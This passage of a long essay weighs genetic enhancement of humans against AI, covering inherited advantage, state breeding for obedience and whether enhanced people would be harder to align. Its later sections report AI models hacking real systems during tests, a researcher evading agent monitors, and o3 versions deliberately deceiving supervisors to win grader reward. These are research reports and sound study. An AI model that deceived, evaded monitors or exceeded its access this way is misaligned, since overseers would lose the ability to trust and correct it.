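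Embryo editing is likely to improve slowly, because researchers can't tell whether an edit has raised adult intelligence until the child has grown up. They would have to wait until 2050 to judge the 2030 version. If new versions came out every five years, parents would have to buy each one long before anyone knew how well the previous one had worked. Screening could improve faster, because researchers can check a polygenic score against adults who are already alive.

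### How fast an inherited advantage fades

The argument for a hereditary elite also assumes that the advantage lasts across generations. Joseph Henrich, a prominent theorist of how genes and culture evolve together, told D'Agostino that embryo selection will have no lasting genetic consequences unless the wealthy somehow isolate themselves and marry only each other. Otherwise, their descendants will have children with unenhanced people, and the advantage will fade.

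A simple calculation shows how quickly. Suppose that the advantage is additive, meaning that each variant adds its small effect whatever other variants a person has. A child then inherits, on average, half of each parent's advantage. If an enhanced person has an advantage of *A* points over the population average, and the genetic correlation between spouses is *r*, the expected advantage of the spouse is *rA*. The child's expected advantage is the average of the two:

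(*A* + *rA*) / 2 = *A*(1 + *r*) / 2

Each generation therefore keeps a fraction (1 + *r*)/2 of the advantage of the one before. Half the advantage remains if enhanced people marry at random (*r* = 0), and all of it remains if they marry only people with the same advantage (*r* = 1). When the elite is a small part of the population, *r* is roughly the share of its members who marry each other, so 0.4 means about two in five do. The table shows what happens to a strong enhancement of 50 IQ points in families that buy it only once.

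| Genetic correlation between spouses | First generation | Children | Grandchildren | Great-grandchildren |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 50 | 35 | 24.5 | 17.2 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 45 | 40.5 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Henrich is right that only a completely closed group keeps its advantage forever, but a partly closed group can keep it for a long time. With a correlation of 0.4, the advantage halves in about two generations, or 60 years. With a correlation of 0.8, it takes between six and seven generations, or about two centuries, which is long enough for a ruling class to do a great deal of harm. A visible gap of 50 points might raise the correlation, since enhanced people would meet at the same universities and workplaces, and their parents might behave like Silver's GenRich.

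If every couple has two children and marriage is random, the elite's advantage spreads to other families while the total stays the same. One person with 50 extra points has two children with 25 each and four grandchildren with 12.5 each. Other families gain little if the elite was small, though. If 1 per cent of people each gained 50 points, complete mixing would raise the average by half a point.

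These figures are also only averages. From the grandchildren onwards, chromosome shuffling gives some descendants many more of the useful variants than others. Parents could screen their embryos and choose those that had inherited the most, which would slow the decline without new editing.

Families can stop the decline by paying for enhancement again in each generation. D'Agostino makes this point in reply to Henrich, arguing that a genetic class can form even if the rich don't marry only each other, as long as enough people can pay for what others leave to chance. In the example, a family that marries at random needs to buy 25 points in each generation to keep its advantage of 50, but only 15 if the correlation between spouses is 0.4. More generally, if a family buys *g* points in every generation and the correlation is *r*, its advantage settles at 2*g*/(1 − *r*), where the purchase exactly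 replaces the loss. For the 2.5-point gain that the 2019 estimate gave for screening five embryos, the lasting advantage is 5 points with random marriage and about 8 with a correlation of 0.4. Repeated use of the small gains available now would therefore produce a modest lasting difference. With strong enhancement, the formula soon gives implausibly high figures, and the limits of the technology or of human biology would hold these families back.

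Henrich's objection therefore does not refute Silver's story. A single gain of 50 points would shrink to less than one by 2350, after about twelve generations with a correlation of 0.4, but each generation of the GenRich adds to what it inherited. Some people in the industry expect the same. A partner at Founders Fund, which invested in Nucleus Genomics, told the Washington Post that in the future embryo selection will be "the trust fund". Herasight's in-house philosopher has said that repeated selection could produce an intelligence gap between the enhanced and the unenhanced.

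An elite's need to keep paying for enhancement is also a weakness. If it lost its money, or if its rivals could get the same treatment at public expense, it would have only its inherited genes. The advantage from those genes would shrink with each generation unless the elite's members married almost entirely among themselves. A revolution that confiscated their fortunes would therefore also remove most of their genetic advantage, but only after two or three generations.

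### Claims to a higher moral status

An elite that thought itself a better kind of being might treat others worse than an elite that was merely richer. Moral status is how much a being's interests and rights count, and most people think a human has a higher status than a dog. If enhanced people were as far above everyone else as humans are above dogs, they might claim a right to overrule or even sacrifice unenhanced people.

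Buchanan doubts that any enhancement could justify giving some people a higher moral status than others. He regards personhood as a threshold. Anyone who can respond to reasons, and answer to others for doing so, is a person, and all persons have the same status however far past the threshold they are. Beings with much greater abilities might deserve more admiration, but not stronger rights. Some philosophers disagree, arguing that if greater capacities can raise people above animals, still greater capacities might raise "post-persons" above people. One conclusion they draw is that nobody should risk creating such beings. Buchanan's position also depends on basing status on respect for beings who can reason. People who base it on a being's interests would have to defend equality in some other way.

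What people believe about enhancement may affect the distribution of power more than which philosophers are right. Abdellaoui and colleagues note that rigid class systems have often survived because of religious beliefs that gave rulers a divine mandate, and those beliefs worked whether or not they were true. Martschenko and Trejo similarly argue that if people think children selected through embryo screening are better than others, they may treat them differently even if the selection achieved nothing. Companies that exaggerate the small gains available now could therefore help create a class distinction before there is any real difference. Sparrow fears that obsolescence would also weaken belief in equality, because each generation would appear to be an improved version of the last.

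However, an enhanced minority could sincerely accept that everyone's rights count equally and still conclude that it should govern because it makes better decisions.

### Selection by the state

Silver expected parents to control the technology because they want successful children more than governments do. He thought Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* was wrong to imagine a world state breeding people for their places in society. Buchanan asks what "a reasonably liberal and democratic society" may do, and Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews criticises him for neglecting the effects of enhancement in other societies. A dictatorship could use enhancement for different purposes.

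In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter on how totalitarian rule might become permanent, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) describes how a regime could select for obedience. This would not count as enhancement, but it would use the same polygenic scores and the same work on embryos. In a passage he reprints in *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, the mildest version is a genetic test that keeps people predisposed to critical thinking out of the ruling party. A harsher regime could sterilise or murder them, or use selective abortion. An advanced one could take over reproduction completely, breed loyal citizens in test tubes and raise them in state orphanages.

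The purpose of selection would be to solve the problem of succession. In his summary of the chapter on Econlib (2005), Caplan observes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let people return to fairly normal lives after Mao. A secret sceptic can rise through the party, wait for the old leader to die and then dismantle the system. Caplan thinks that even a short period of selection would leave such a person almost no chance of reaching the top.

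*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the subject, lists war, resistance and failed succession as the usual ways totalitarian states have ended. A docile population and loyal heirs would remove the last two. In *Our Posthuman Future*, Fukuyama recalls that people linked the fall of the Soviet empire to cheap computers, televisions and fax machines, which had broken the state's monopoly over information. But a population selected for conformity might not resist even with better access to information.

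Caplan distinguishes selection by governments from selection by parents. Because parents want different things, he expects their choices to produce a healthier and cleverer version of today's varied population, and he concludes that people should limit governments and leave the technology alone. The history of sex selection is less reassuring about parents. D'Agostino points out that when China limited most families to one child, the government never told them to have boys, but so many preferred sons that the country now has over 30 million more men than women. If many parents preferred obedient children, perhaps because disobedient ones got into trouble with the police, a dictator could get much of what he wanted without ordering it.

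The first of several practical limits on state selection is that genes would probably predict obedience poorly. Political orientation is partly heritable, but so is education, and even a study of three million people produced a genetic score that explains only 12 to 16 per cent of the differences in education among Europeans. About half of that comes from wealth running in families and from people marrying others like themselves. Researchers in a dictatorship would also have trouble building a score for obedience, because people asked about their loyalty have good reason to lie. But a regime could use a prediction too weak for any parent to rely on. With a million applicants for a thousand posts, it could wrongly reject most of the loyal ones and still fill every post.

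Breeding loyal officials would also take decades. A test for party membership could begin at once, but children bred for loyalty would need about twenty years to grow up and perhaps another thirty to reach high office. Until then the regime would depend on officials from the unselected population, who might object to the program. A dictator who could replace officials with AI would not have to wait. Selecting for obedience might also produce poor officials, because a willingness to question things is useful in scientists and generals.

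Public revulsion might stop some governments. On Econlib, the economist Caplan says he isn't worried about Western societies, where most people see state control of reproduction as totalitarian and recoil from the US Supreme Court's 1927 decision to allow compulsory sterilisation. That attitude is fairly recent. Abdellaoui and colleagues report that eugenics, the movement to improve populations by controlling who had children, once had supporters in many countries and across the political spectrum, and that forced or coercive sterilisation continues in several countries today.

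Competition from other states is the limit Caplan takes most seriously. A totalitarian regime that shuts its future leaders off from foreign ideas will fall dangerously behind freer rivals, but if it lets them learn from abroad, some may lose faith in the system. Breeding for loyalty would ease this dilemma, because the heirs could study foreign science with less risk of conversion. If such breeding also made them worse at science, the rivals would still pull ahead. Caplan names movement towards world government as the great political danger, alongside any technology that helps with succession, because a world state would have no competitors to fall behind and could keep obedient, unimaginative officials indefinitely.

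## The case that enhanced people would be harder to align than AI

Anyone who creates highly intelligent people and hopes they will treat others well is trying to shape people's motives before they are born, as a dictator who bred loyal officials would be. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who has also worked in computational neuroscience, argued in November 2025 that this is harder than shaping an AI's motives. A society with many people far cleverer than anyone alive today would come to depend on their decisions, so it would need to be confident that their aims were good. He thinks engineers have much better tools for giving good aims to an AI than anyone has for giving them to a person. If they fail with AI systems, which they design and can edit, he sees no hope of succeeding with people.

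His argument concerns enhancement far beyond what any existing method can do. He imagines laboratories making millions of embryos from lab-made eggs and sperm, selecting and editing them over several rounds, and perhaps reaching IQs in the 300s. That figure assumes the small effects of genes keep adding up far outside the range anyone has observed, and he advises treating it with caution. But he thinks millions of people who only matched the greatest geniuses in history would still transform science and the economy.

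### Human motives

Millidge regards people as the worst case for alignment. They want power, status, pleasure and their own survival, and these desires often set them against the common good. Clever sociopaths can plan betrayals and coups, and can behave well while someone is judging them. Ordinary people often become worse people when they gain great wealth or power. AI researchers fear that their systems might develop such traits, which humans are already known to have.

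Yudkowsky and Soares think enhanced people would be easier to align than AI. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they write that humans come "pre-aligned", because the smartest people share the basic prosocial motives of everyone else. They expect a huge gulf in thought and motivation between people and AI, even AI that has learned to sound human, but no such gulf between ordinary people and modestly enhanced ones. On this view, enhanced researchers would have an alignment problem only in the weak sense that any organisation has one, because its members have their own interests.

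The two sides judge people by different standards. The average person is selfish compared with a saint but kind compared with a mind that has arbitrary goals. Familiar kinds of selfishness are also easier to plan for. Elections, audits and independent courts exist because people want power, and they work reasonably well against rulers who are about as clever as the people watching them, but they might work less well against people of unprecedented intelligence. According to *HIA and X-risk part 2*, society could be worse at instilling values in such people, telling when they were lying or mistaken, understanding their work and punishing them. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid much of this difficulty by proposing modest, gradual gains, whereas overseers could not follow what Millidge's supergeniuses were doing.

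Enhancement might also reach an unusual group first. According to tsvibt, parents who ignored strong reasons for caution might tend to be reckless, overconfident, or keen to enlist their children in a cause. Enhanced people might become more selfish if others persecuted them. The first generation's motives could therefore be worse than the average person's, though with open access these early users would soon be a small share of all enhanced people.

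### Inspecting and correcting a mind

Much of Millidge's argument is about control. The developers of an AI know how it learns, what data it learned from and what its training rewarded, even if they cannot predict every thought it will have. Neuroscientists have no comparable account of the brain. Many AI systems also write out their reasoning before they act, in a "chain of thought" that people can read. When a system does not, researchers can look for signs of its reasoning in its internal computations, and can do so without the system detecting it. Brain scanners pick up much cruder signals, and people can tell when they are being scanned.

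Developers can also pause an AI or run several copies through different tests. If it turns out to be hostile, they can restore an earlier version and retrain it, or try to edit the harmful tendency directly. They choose what it learns from, whereas children find their own sources and often conclude the opposite of what adults tell them. The designer of an enhanced person would control only the genome, and would need to know in great detail how genes affect character. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that anyone can edit a brain this way, but they think people can understand modestly enhanced people without such tools because their minds would be so alike.

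Anthropic recently searched the behaviour of its Claude models more thoroughly than any employer could search its staff's. On four occasions, Claude models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company scanned about 481 million transcripts of model activity for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan had flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. However, an earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three of the incidents, because it overlooked a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Using Claude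 to review Claude is another weakness, since the reviewer might share the flaws of the model under review.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) comes close to directly comparing a human with an AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, placed a researcher inside Anthropic to test the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, largely because the researcher's thinking was hidden from them. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost immediately, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

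People can at least examine their own values. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, the post on brain implants, suggests that people whose introspection improved along with their intelligence might notice their values drifting and correct them. It acknowledges that most newly powerful people do this badly. It also describes a patient with an electrode in her brain who found that pressing a button gave her erotic pleasure and neglected everything else to keep pressing it. Introspection helps people who want to stay good, but it gives outsiders no way to check whether they have. A commenter on the post suggests looking for people who have kept promises that hurt their own interests when they expected no reward. That test could work for adults who want an implant, but not for embryos.

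### Many people and slow experiments

An AI developer has to align only one system and can then copy it. Millidge argues that alignment would have to succeed separately for each enhanced person, because each would be a new combination of genes and experiences. He suspects that even clones raised in similar homes would turn out differently. Yudkowsky and Soares propose safeguards that rely partly on a well-designed institution, so not every enhanced person would have to be trustworthy.

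Experiments on people are also slow. A developer can train many versions of an AI, change one thing in each and compare the results. Researchers who wanted to know how a genetic change affects adult character would face the same 20-year wait as those testing edits for intelligence. Creating children for an experiment would also raise ethical problems. During that wait, researchers would have only statistical studies of people who already exist, few of whom are far above the normal range. If IQ followed a bell curve exactly, about one person in 3.5 million would score 175 or more. That is roughly 2,300 people worldwide, far fewer than the three million whose data was used to build the genetic score for education.

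Raising intelligence slowly, as Yudkowsky and Soares require, would let people check each step before taking the next. But with embryo methods, a gain of 50 points would take about a century if each generation gained 10 points and had to grow up before the next was started. A mistake would at least involve only a small change in a limited number of people. Millidge himself acknowledges that after the first highly enhanced children were born, everyone else would have ten to twenty years' warning before those children could do much.

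Millidge then asks what anyone could do if warned that a tenth of the children had grown up to be brilliant sociopaths who were plotting to take over. A government could execute them, imprison them for life or try to re-educate them by force, and he thinks any of these would lead quickly to a dystopia. Most people see little wrong with switching off or retraining a hostile AI, though he allows that they may be mistaken. Governments already have some less drastic options for people, such as prosecuting conspiracy and vetting anyone who will be given secrets or weapons. But these measures require evidence against particular people, and very clever conspirators might leave little. Restricting all enhanced people instead would punish the innocent nine-tenths and give them a reason to side with the conspirators.

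### Where human values come from

Millidge and his opponents also disagree about why people are decent. He thinks the moral values that people most want AI to have are mainly cultural. Evolution gave humans a need to cooperate, but they learn ideals such as selflessness from one another, largely through language, and these ideals often conflict with their instincts. Language models can learn these ideals too, because they are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and Millidge points out that they already understand contemporary morality well. On this view, an enhanced person's human brain gives them no special access to human values.

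Yudkowsky and Soares think the brain matters more. If kindness depends on emotions that evolution built into people, text describes the results of those emotions but doesn't give an AI the emotions themselves. An AI might understand morality without caring about it, just as a con artist usually knows exactly what his victims consider honest.

Both accounts could be partly right. Biology may give most children a capacity for sympathy and guilt, while culture influences whom they sympathise with and what they feel guilty about. An enhanced child in an ordinary family would then have both, while a language model would have only the culture. But normal human feelings have often failed to protect outsiders. Slave owners could love their own children and still keep other people enslaved. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* lists weaker empathy for outsiders among the worrying tendencies that most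 people inherit, and enhanced people might come to see everyone else as outsiders.

Millidge also notes that modern values would have appalled most past societies, and he sees no reason to expect enhanced people's values to stay fixed. Defining whatever they come to value as right doesn't answer this concern, because one could define an AI's values as right in the same way. But the values of unenhanced descendants could change too, so this counts against enhancement only if greater intelligence would make values change faster or leave other people with less influence over the change.

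Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Millidge partly because they are considering gains of different sizes. They imagine people one or two steps beyond Einstein, while he imagines people who could be many standard deviations beyond anyone alive. A gain of 50 IQ points would take an average person to 150, a level that many people have already reached without becoming alien to their neighbours. The same gain would take someone at 150 to 200, a level nobody has any experience with. The case for expecting enhanced people to be like the rest of humanity is therefore much stronger for the first person than for the second. It is also stronger for methods that choose among naturally occurring combinations of genes than for methods that build combinations no human has ever had.

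### Raising intelligence before moral character

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu raised a related worry in their 2008 paper *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement*. A few states gained the power to destroy the world with nuclear weapons in the middle of the 20th century. Persson and Savulescu expect perhaps millions of people to have such power during this century, through biological weapons and other new technologies. They argue that cognitive enhancement would speed up science and so give a morally corrupt minority better ways to cause harm. They conclude that making people more moral, perhaps through drugs or genetic changes that increase altruism and fairness, is more urgent than making them smarter.

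In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, tsvibt illustrates a similar objection with a three-year-old. A child who gained an adult's strength would be a disaster without also gaining an adult's self-control, but would do little damage with both. Raising people's IQ without raising their wisdom might make humanity dangerous in the same way. A commenter on the post adds that very few of the millions of people with very high IQs are working on the dangers of AI, which suggests that intelligence does little to improve people's judgement about what matters most.

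Critics reply that the delay would be dangerous too. The philosopher John Harris objected that Persson and Savulescu's proposal would postpone discoveries that save lives, according to Gordon and Ragonese in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*. Gordon and Ragonese add that it would postpone moral enhancement, which needs a great deal of science that nobody has done yet. In *The perils of failing to enhance*, Fenton (2010) likewise thinks that cleverer scientists are the most likely to find a safe way to improve moral character, so refusing to enhance them is the greater danger. Their objection would be weaker if moral enhancement needed only a little more research, but no one yet knows how to make a population reliably kinder.

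*On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) argues that cognitive and moral enhancement overlap because thinking well partly depends on moral qualities. Anyone who aims to improve people's thinking must therefore also aim to improve some of those qualities. For example, a scientist who won't listen to critics or admit mistakes is a worse scientist as well as a worse colleague. This is plausible for education, where a teacher can encourage fairness and clear reasoning together, but less so for ranking embryos by a polygenic score for IQ, which selects for whatever raises test results.

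Moral enhancement would also need somebody to decide what counts as moral. Persson and Savulescu start from the premise that people's moral character is poor, and *Moral enhancement wont work for the very reason it is claimed* (2014) points out that these same people would have to write the policies. If the programme were compulsory, a government could define loyalty as a virtue, which would give it much the same tool as the selection for obedience that Caplan fears.

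Persson and Savulescu are mainly concerned with destruction, which a single person might be able to cause. Ruling a country takes many helpers, so a few malicious geniuses in a large, decent population are more dangerous as terrorists than as tyrants.

### Intelligence and conduct in people

People already differ in intelligence, so researchers can check whether the cleverer ones behave worse. On average they seem to behave slightly better.

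In *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2014) sorted volunteers into groups by intelligence test score and had them play a game in pairs. Each player gains by cheating in any single round, but both do better over many rounds if they cooperate. The groups began with similar rates of cooperation. In the more intelligent groups the rate rose until almost everyone cooperated, while in the others it fell. When the experimenters made each game likely to end sooner, the difference vanished. The more intelligent players seem to have cooperated because they saw that it would benefit them. So the result is much more encouraging if enhanced people still need others than if they don't.

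Ruffle and Tobol (2017) found a similar pattern for honesty in *Clever Enough to Tell the Truth*. They had 427 Israeli soldiers roll a die in private and report the result. Each point reported earned a soldier half an hour's earlier release from the base, and no individual liar could be caught. Soldiers with higher scores on the army's entrance assessment reported more honestly on average. However, the prize was only a few hours of leave, so the result is weak evidence of how the same soldiers would behave if they could gain control of the army.

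*Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012) used a far larger sample, comparing the intelligence scores of 700,514 Swedish men at about age 18 with their convictions for violent crime. Men with higher scores had fewer convictions, with a coefficient of −0.19 in the statistical model. Among full brothers, who share a home and half their genes, the coefficient was only −0.10. About half of the association therefore seems to come from factors that brothers share, so raising a child's intelligence would probably reduce violence by less than the raw figure suggests. Convictions also leave out criminals who are never caught, some of whom may be highly intelligent.

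The link is even weaker for psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by callousness and manipulation. *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019) combined earlier research and found a correlation of −0.07 with intelligence, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be none. More intelligent people scored slightly lower on emotional coldness but slightly higher on the interpersonal side of psychopathy, which includes superficial charm and deceit.

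Such a correlation would give little protection, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the relationship is causal and stays linear at higher IQs. A gain of 50 IQ points, or 3.3 standard deviations, would then lower a person's expected psychopathy by 3.3 × 0.07, or about 0.23 standard deviations. If 1 per cent of people now have psychopathic traits above some dangerous level, about 0.5 per cent of enhanced people would. A million enhanced people would still include around 5,000 dangerous ones, and they would be much cleverer than before.

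Nobody knows whether the trend continues at much higher IQs. Few people in these studies had IQs above 145, and none lived among people who were nearly all 50 points below them. That gap may matter more for power than the score itself, because it determines whether other people can notice a deception or organise against it. The studies provide no evidence that intelligence makes people wicked, or that strong enhancement would leave no wicked minority.

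### Misalignment in current AI

Researchers can change an AI system's beliefs and observe what it does, which nobody could do so precisely to a person. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to study a kind of misalignment that can arise in reinforcement learning. In this training, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and whatever scores well is strengthened. The model may learn to do what its developers intend, or whatever it believes the grader will reward. Its behaviour looks the same in both cases until what the grader rewards differs from what the developers intend.

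The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, created such conflicts by giving models false beliefs. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a world where the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on documents describing the reverse. Each copy then did a programming job in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by using it.

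The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the job, and 9 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. It also grew in a second test, which tempted the models to falsify reports to a regulator.

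In one run, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the late version recalled that OpenAI's leaders regarded any broken commitment as a serious failure. It reasoned that it would fail the grader's tests if it kept its word. It then described its plan as "explicit deception" and carried it out. Millidge is right that language models can learn human morality from text, but knowing what its developers considered honest did not make this model behave honestly.

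Højmark and colleagues also used choices with no moral content, such as whether to write single or double quotation marks in code, to check that they were measuring a general tendency. Across 14 programming tests, later versions sided more with the grader when its supposed preferences conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leaders or European law. Training made little difference when the conflict did not involve the grader. The researchers also tested two models that another organisation's training had led to cheat on programming tests. One shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The other shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for its original.

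These results weaken Millidge's point about retraining. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward receives full marks, so the training has nothing to correct. Punishing bad behaviour may only teach the model which situations carry a penalty. Reading its written reasoning may not reveal the problem either, because some models think about their graders without writing it down. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of being graded, even though neither the instructions nor its written reasoning mentioned grading. A model that mainly pursues a high score might, in the extreme case, try to seize control of the scoring.

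The experiment followed only one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on false documents may have changed the models in other ways. The versions had no safety training, so the figures do not apply to the o3 that OpenAI released.

Anthropic's models have misbehaved outside deliberate tests of honesty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the company's hacking incidents partly on poor security and partly on two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Neither fault is a desire for power, and both are common in people. Outsiders depend heavily on the company for such explanations. The criticisms listed in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) include a letter to Congress that attributed such incidents to misconfiguration, not misaligned goals.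 Anthropic later walked back the letter.

Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that the risk of its models' misalignment causing a catastrophe was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could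 have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

So the developers of one of the leading AI systems have nearly all the tools on Millidge's list, but outside experts still cannot confidently rule out that the system has bad aims. The main reason to think it is safe is that it is too weak to cause a catastrophe, which would not be true of a superintelligence.

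### One hostile person and many hostile copies

Even if a person and an AI were equally likely to be hostile, the results would differ, because an AI can run as many copies with the same aims. Suppose the chance is 1 in 100, and compare 1,000 enhanced people with 1,000 copies of one model. On average, ten agents are hostile in each case. If the people's aims are independent, at least one person is almost certain to be hostile, but the chance that more than 30 are is below one in a million. There is a 99 per cent chance that none of the copies is hostile and a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 are.

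Real cases lie between these extremes. If *N* is the number of agents, *p* the chance that any one of them is hostile and *ρ* the correlation between one agent's hostility and another's, the standard deviation of the number of hostile agents is:

√(*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*])

In the example, this is about 3 when the correlation *ρ* is 0, about 32 when it is only 0.1, and about 100 when it is 1. Enhanced people could become correlated if laboratories gave them the same edits, or if they grew up together and formed the close community that tsvibt worries about. A state that raised all of them in its own schools would increase the correlation further. The human variation that Millidge says makes people hard to align also makes it unlikely that most enhanced people would turn against everyone else at once.

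Which pattern is more dangerous depends on what a single agent can do alone. If one person can release an engineered disease, a few hostile geniuses are a serious threat, as Persson and Savulescu fear, and a large population will almost certainly contain them. But seizing power usually takes many people working together. A hostile person has to recruit them and risks betrayal each time, whereas copies of a hostile model could already be running in thousands of offices with the same aims.

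Copies of a model can behave differently, because misalignment may appear only in certain situations. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a tendency that a model may show in programming tasks but not in ordinary conversation. Copying also makes repairs easier. If developers find a fault and can correct it, they can replace every copy they control, whereas nobody could correct 1,000 people at once. But they have to find the fault first. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have a severe, pervasive misalignment that it hasn't noticed. If they do, it rates its safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

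## The case that enhancement would come too late or speed up AI

Comparing 1,000 enhanced people with 1,000 copies of a model assumes that both would exist at the same time. Several writers on AI doubt this. If AGI comes decades earlier, it won't matter that enhanced people might have been safer. Another worry is that enhancement would arrive in time but mostly help people build AGI.

### How long each would take

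In 2023 a LessWrong post called *We have to Upgrade* argued that humans could have a good future only by becoming superintelligent themselves, perhaps through brain implants. Its author guessed that this would take about 15 years and that humanity would lose control to AI in about six. In *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, Carl Shulman (2023) was pessimistic about closing the gap, although he had co-written a paper with Bostrom on enhancement through embryo selection. He expected the available methods to achieve little before AGI, and genetic engineering to take decades. He thought even enhanced people could keep up with AGI for only a few weeks or months, because AI would keep improving while their brains stayed much the same. Any benefit from enhancement would have to come earlier, by helping people make better decisions about the first AGI.

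Yudkowsky and Soares favour enhancement but agree that it can't keep people level with AI. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* they compare the attempt to building cyborg horses in 1908 to compete with the Model T. They think a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car may be possible, but engineers will build the racing car first.

Millidge, who thinks people are harder to align than AI, estimated how long it would take to produce millions of highly enhanced people. Laboratories would need to grow human eggs and sperm from other cells, which scientists have so far done only in mice. They would also need artificial wombs and cheap, reliable editing at many places in the genome. He allows 15 to 30 years for these technologies to come into wide use, at least 20 more for the first children to grow up, and a few more for them to solve anything. His total is at least 40 to 50 years,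 while people who work on AI consider ten years a long forecast.

tsvibt's estimate looks much shorter. In a comment under *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he wrote that $200 million to $1 billion might make strong enhancement of embryos technically possible within five or ten years. But he was counting only the technical work before the first births, whereas Millidge was counting the time until the methods were in wide use. Adding 20 years of childhood gives 25 to 30 years on tsvibt's figures and 35 to 50 on Millidge's, so they disagree less than it seems.

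Laboratory work on embryo editing is still at an early stage. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, reported that scientists had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, described a New York company, Origin Genomics, that was still using cells to test a technology for repairing defective genes. Neither project is close to changing the many variants that affect intelligence. Politics could add delay. In 2025 three gene and cell therapy organisations proposed a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing, according to 凤凰网's *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report.

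Meanwhile, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project publishes scenarios of AI development, argued in an interview recorded in July 2026 that superintelligence is probably only a few years away (80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 2026).

tsvibt concedes that embryo methods are almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years, but he doesn't think anyone should be confident that it will. In his view, today's systems owe most of their abilities to imitating human work, and they remain worse than people at learning from few examples and at forming good new concepts. He illustrates the uncertainty by supposing that AGI has the same chance of arriving every year. The table applies this assumption to the dates above, showing the chance that AGI has still not arrived when the first enhanced children grow up.

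| Yearly chance of AGI | After 25 years | After 35 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 49% | 36% |
| 5% | 28% | 17% | 8% |
| 10% | 7% | 2.5% | 0.5% |

Someone who gives AGI even odds of arriving within four years is assuming about a 16 per cent chance each year. At that rate, even if enhancement took only 25 years, it would have about a 1 per cent chance of coming first.

tsvibt replies that a small chance of avoiding extinction is worth a lot. Suppose that AGI would be catastrophic, that enhancement would eventually remove the danger, and that extra effort now would bring that moment forward from 50 years away to 40. If *p* is the yearly chance of AGI, the effort lowers the risk of catastrophe by:

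(1 − *p*)⁴⁰ − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰

This is about five percentage points if *p* is 5 per cent and about one point if it is 10 per cent. Those are large benefits for a field with so few people. But they depend on enhancement eventually working, and AGI would still arrive first in nearly every case after a one-point reduction in risk.

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but tsvibt doubts that it would be quicker overall. Geneticists can learn which genetic variants affect intelligence by studying living people. Nobody has comparable data on what would make an adult brain smarter, so researchers would have to try one method after another, and each trial could take months or years. He says he would probably join an effort to enhance adults on the scale of the Manhattan Project if one existed.

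### Proofs and alignment proposals

By late 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI was solving famous open problems in mathematics. These proofs make tsvibt's wide uncertainty harder to defend, since a system can't copy a proof that no human has found. But they don't show that AGI is imminent, because the skills may not carry over to work that is harder to grade.

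The main reason for wanting enhanced researchers is to solve alignment. Yudkowsky has written that today's civilisation would not solve it even with 30 to 50 years of hard work, and would need enhancement first. The proofs suggest that if a shortage of brainpower were the only obstacle, AI could now supply some of what is missing, decades before any enhanced child could.

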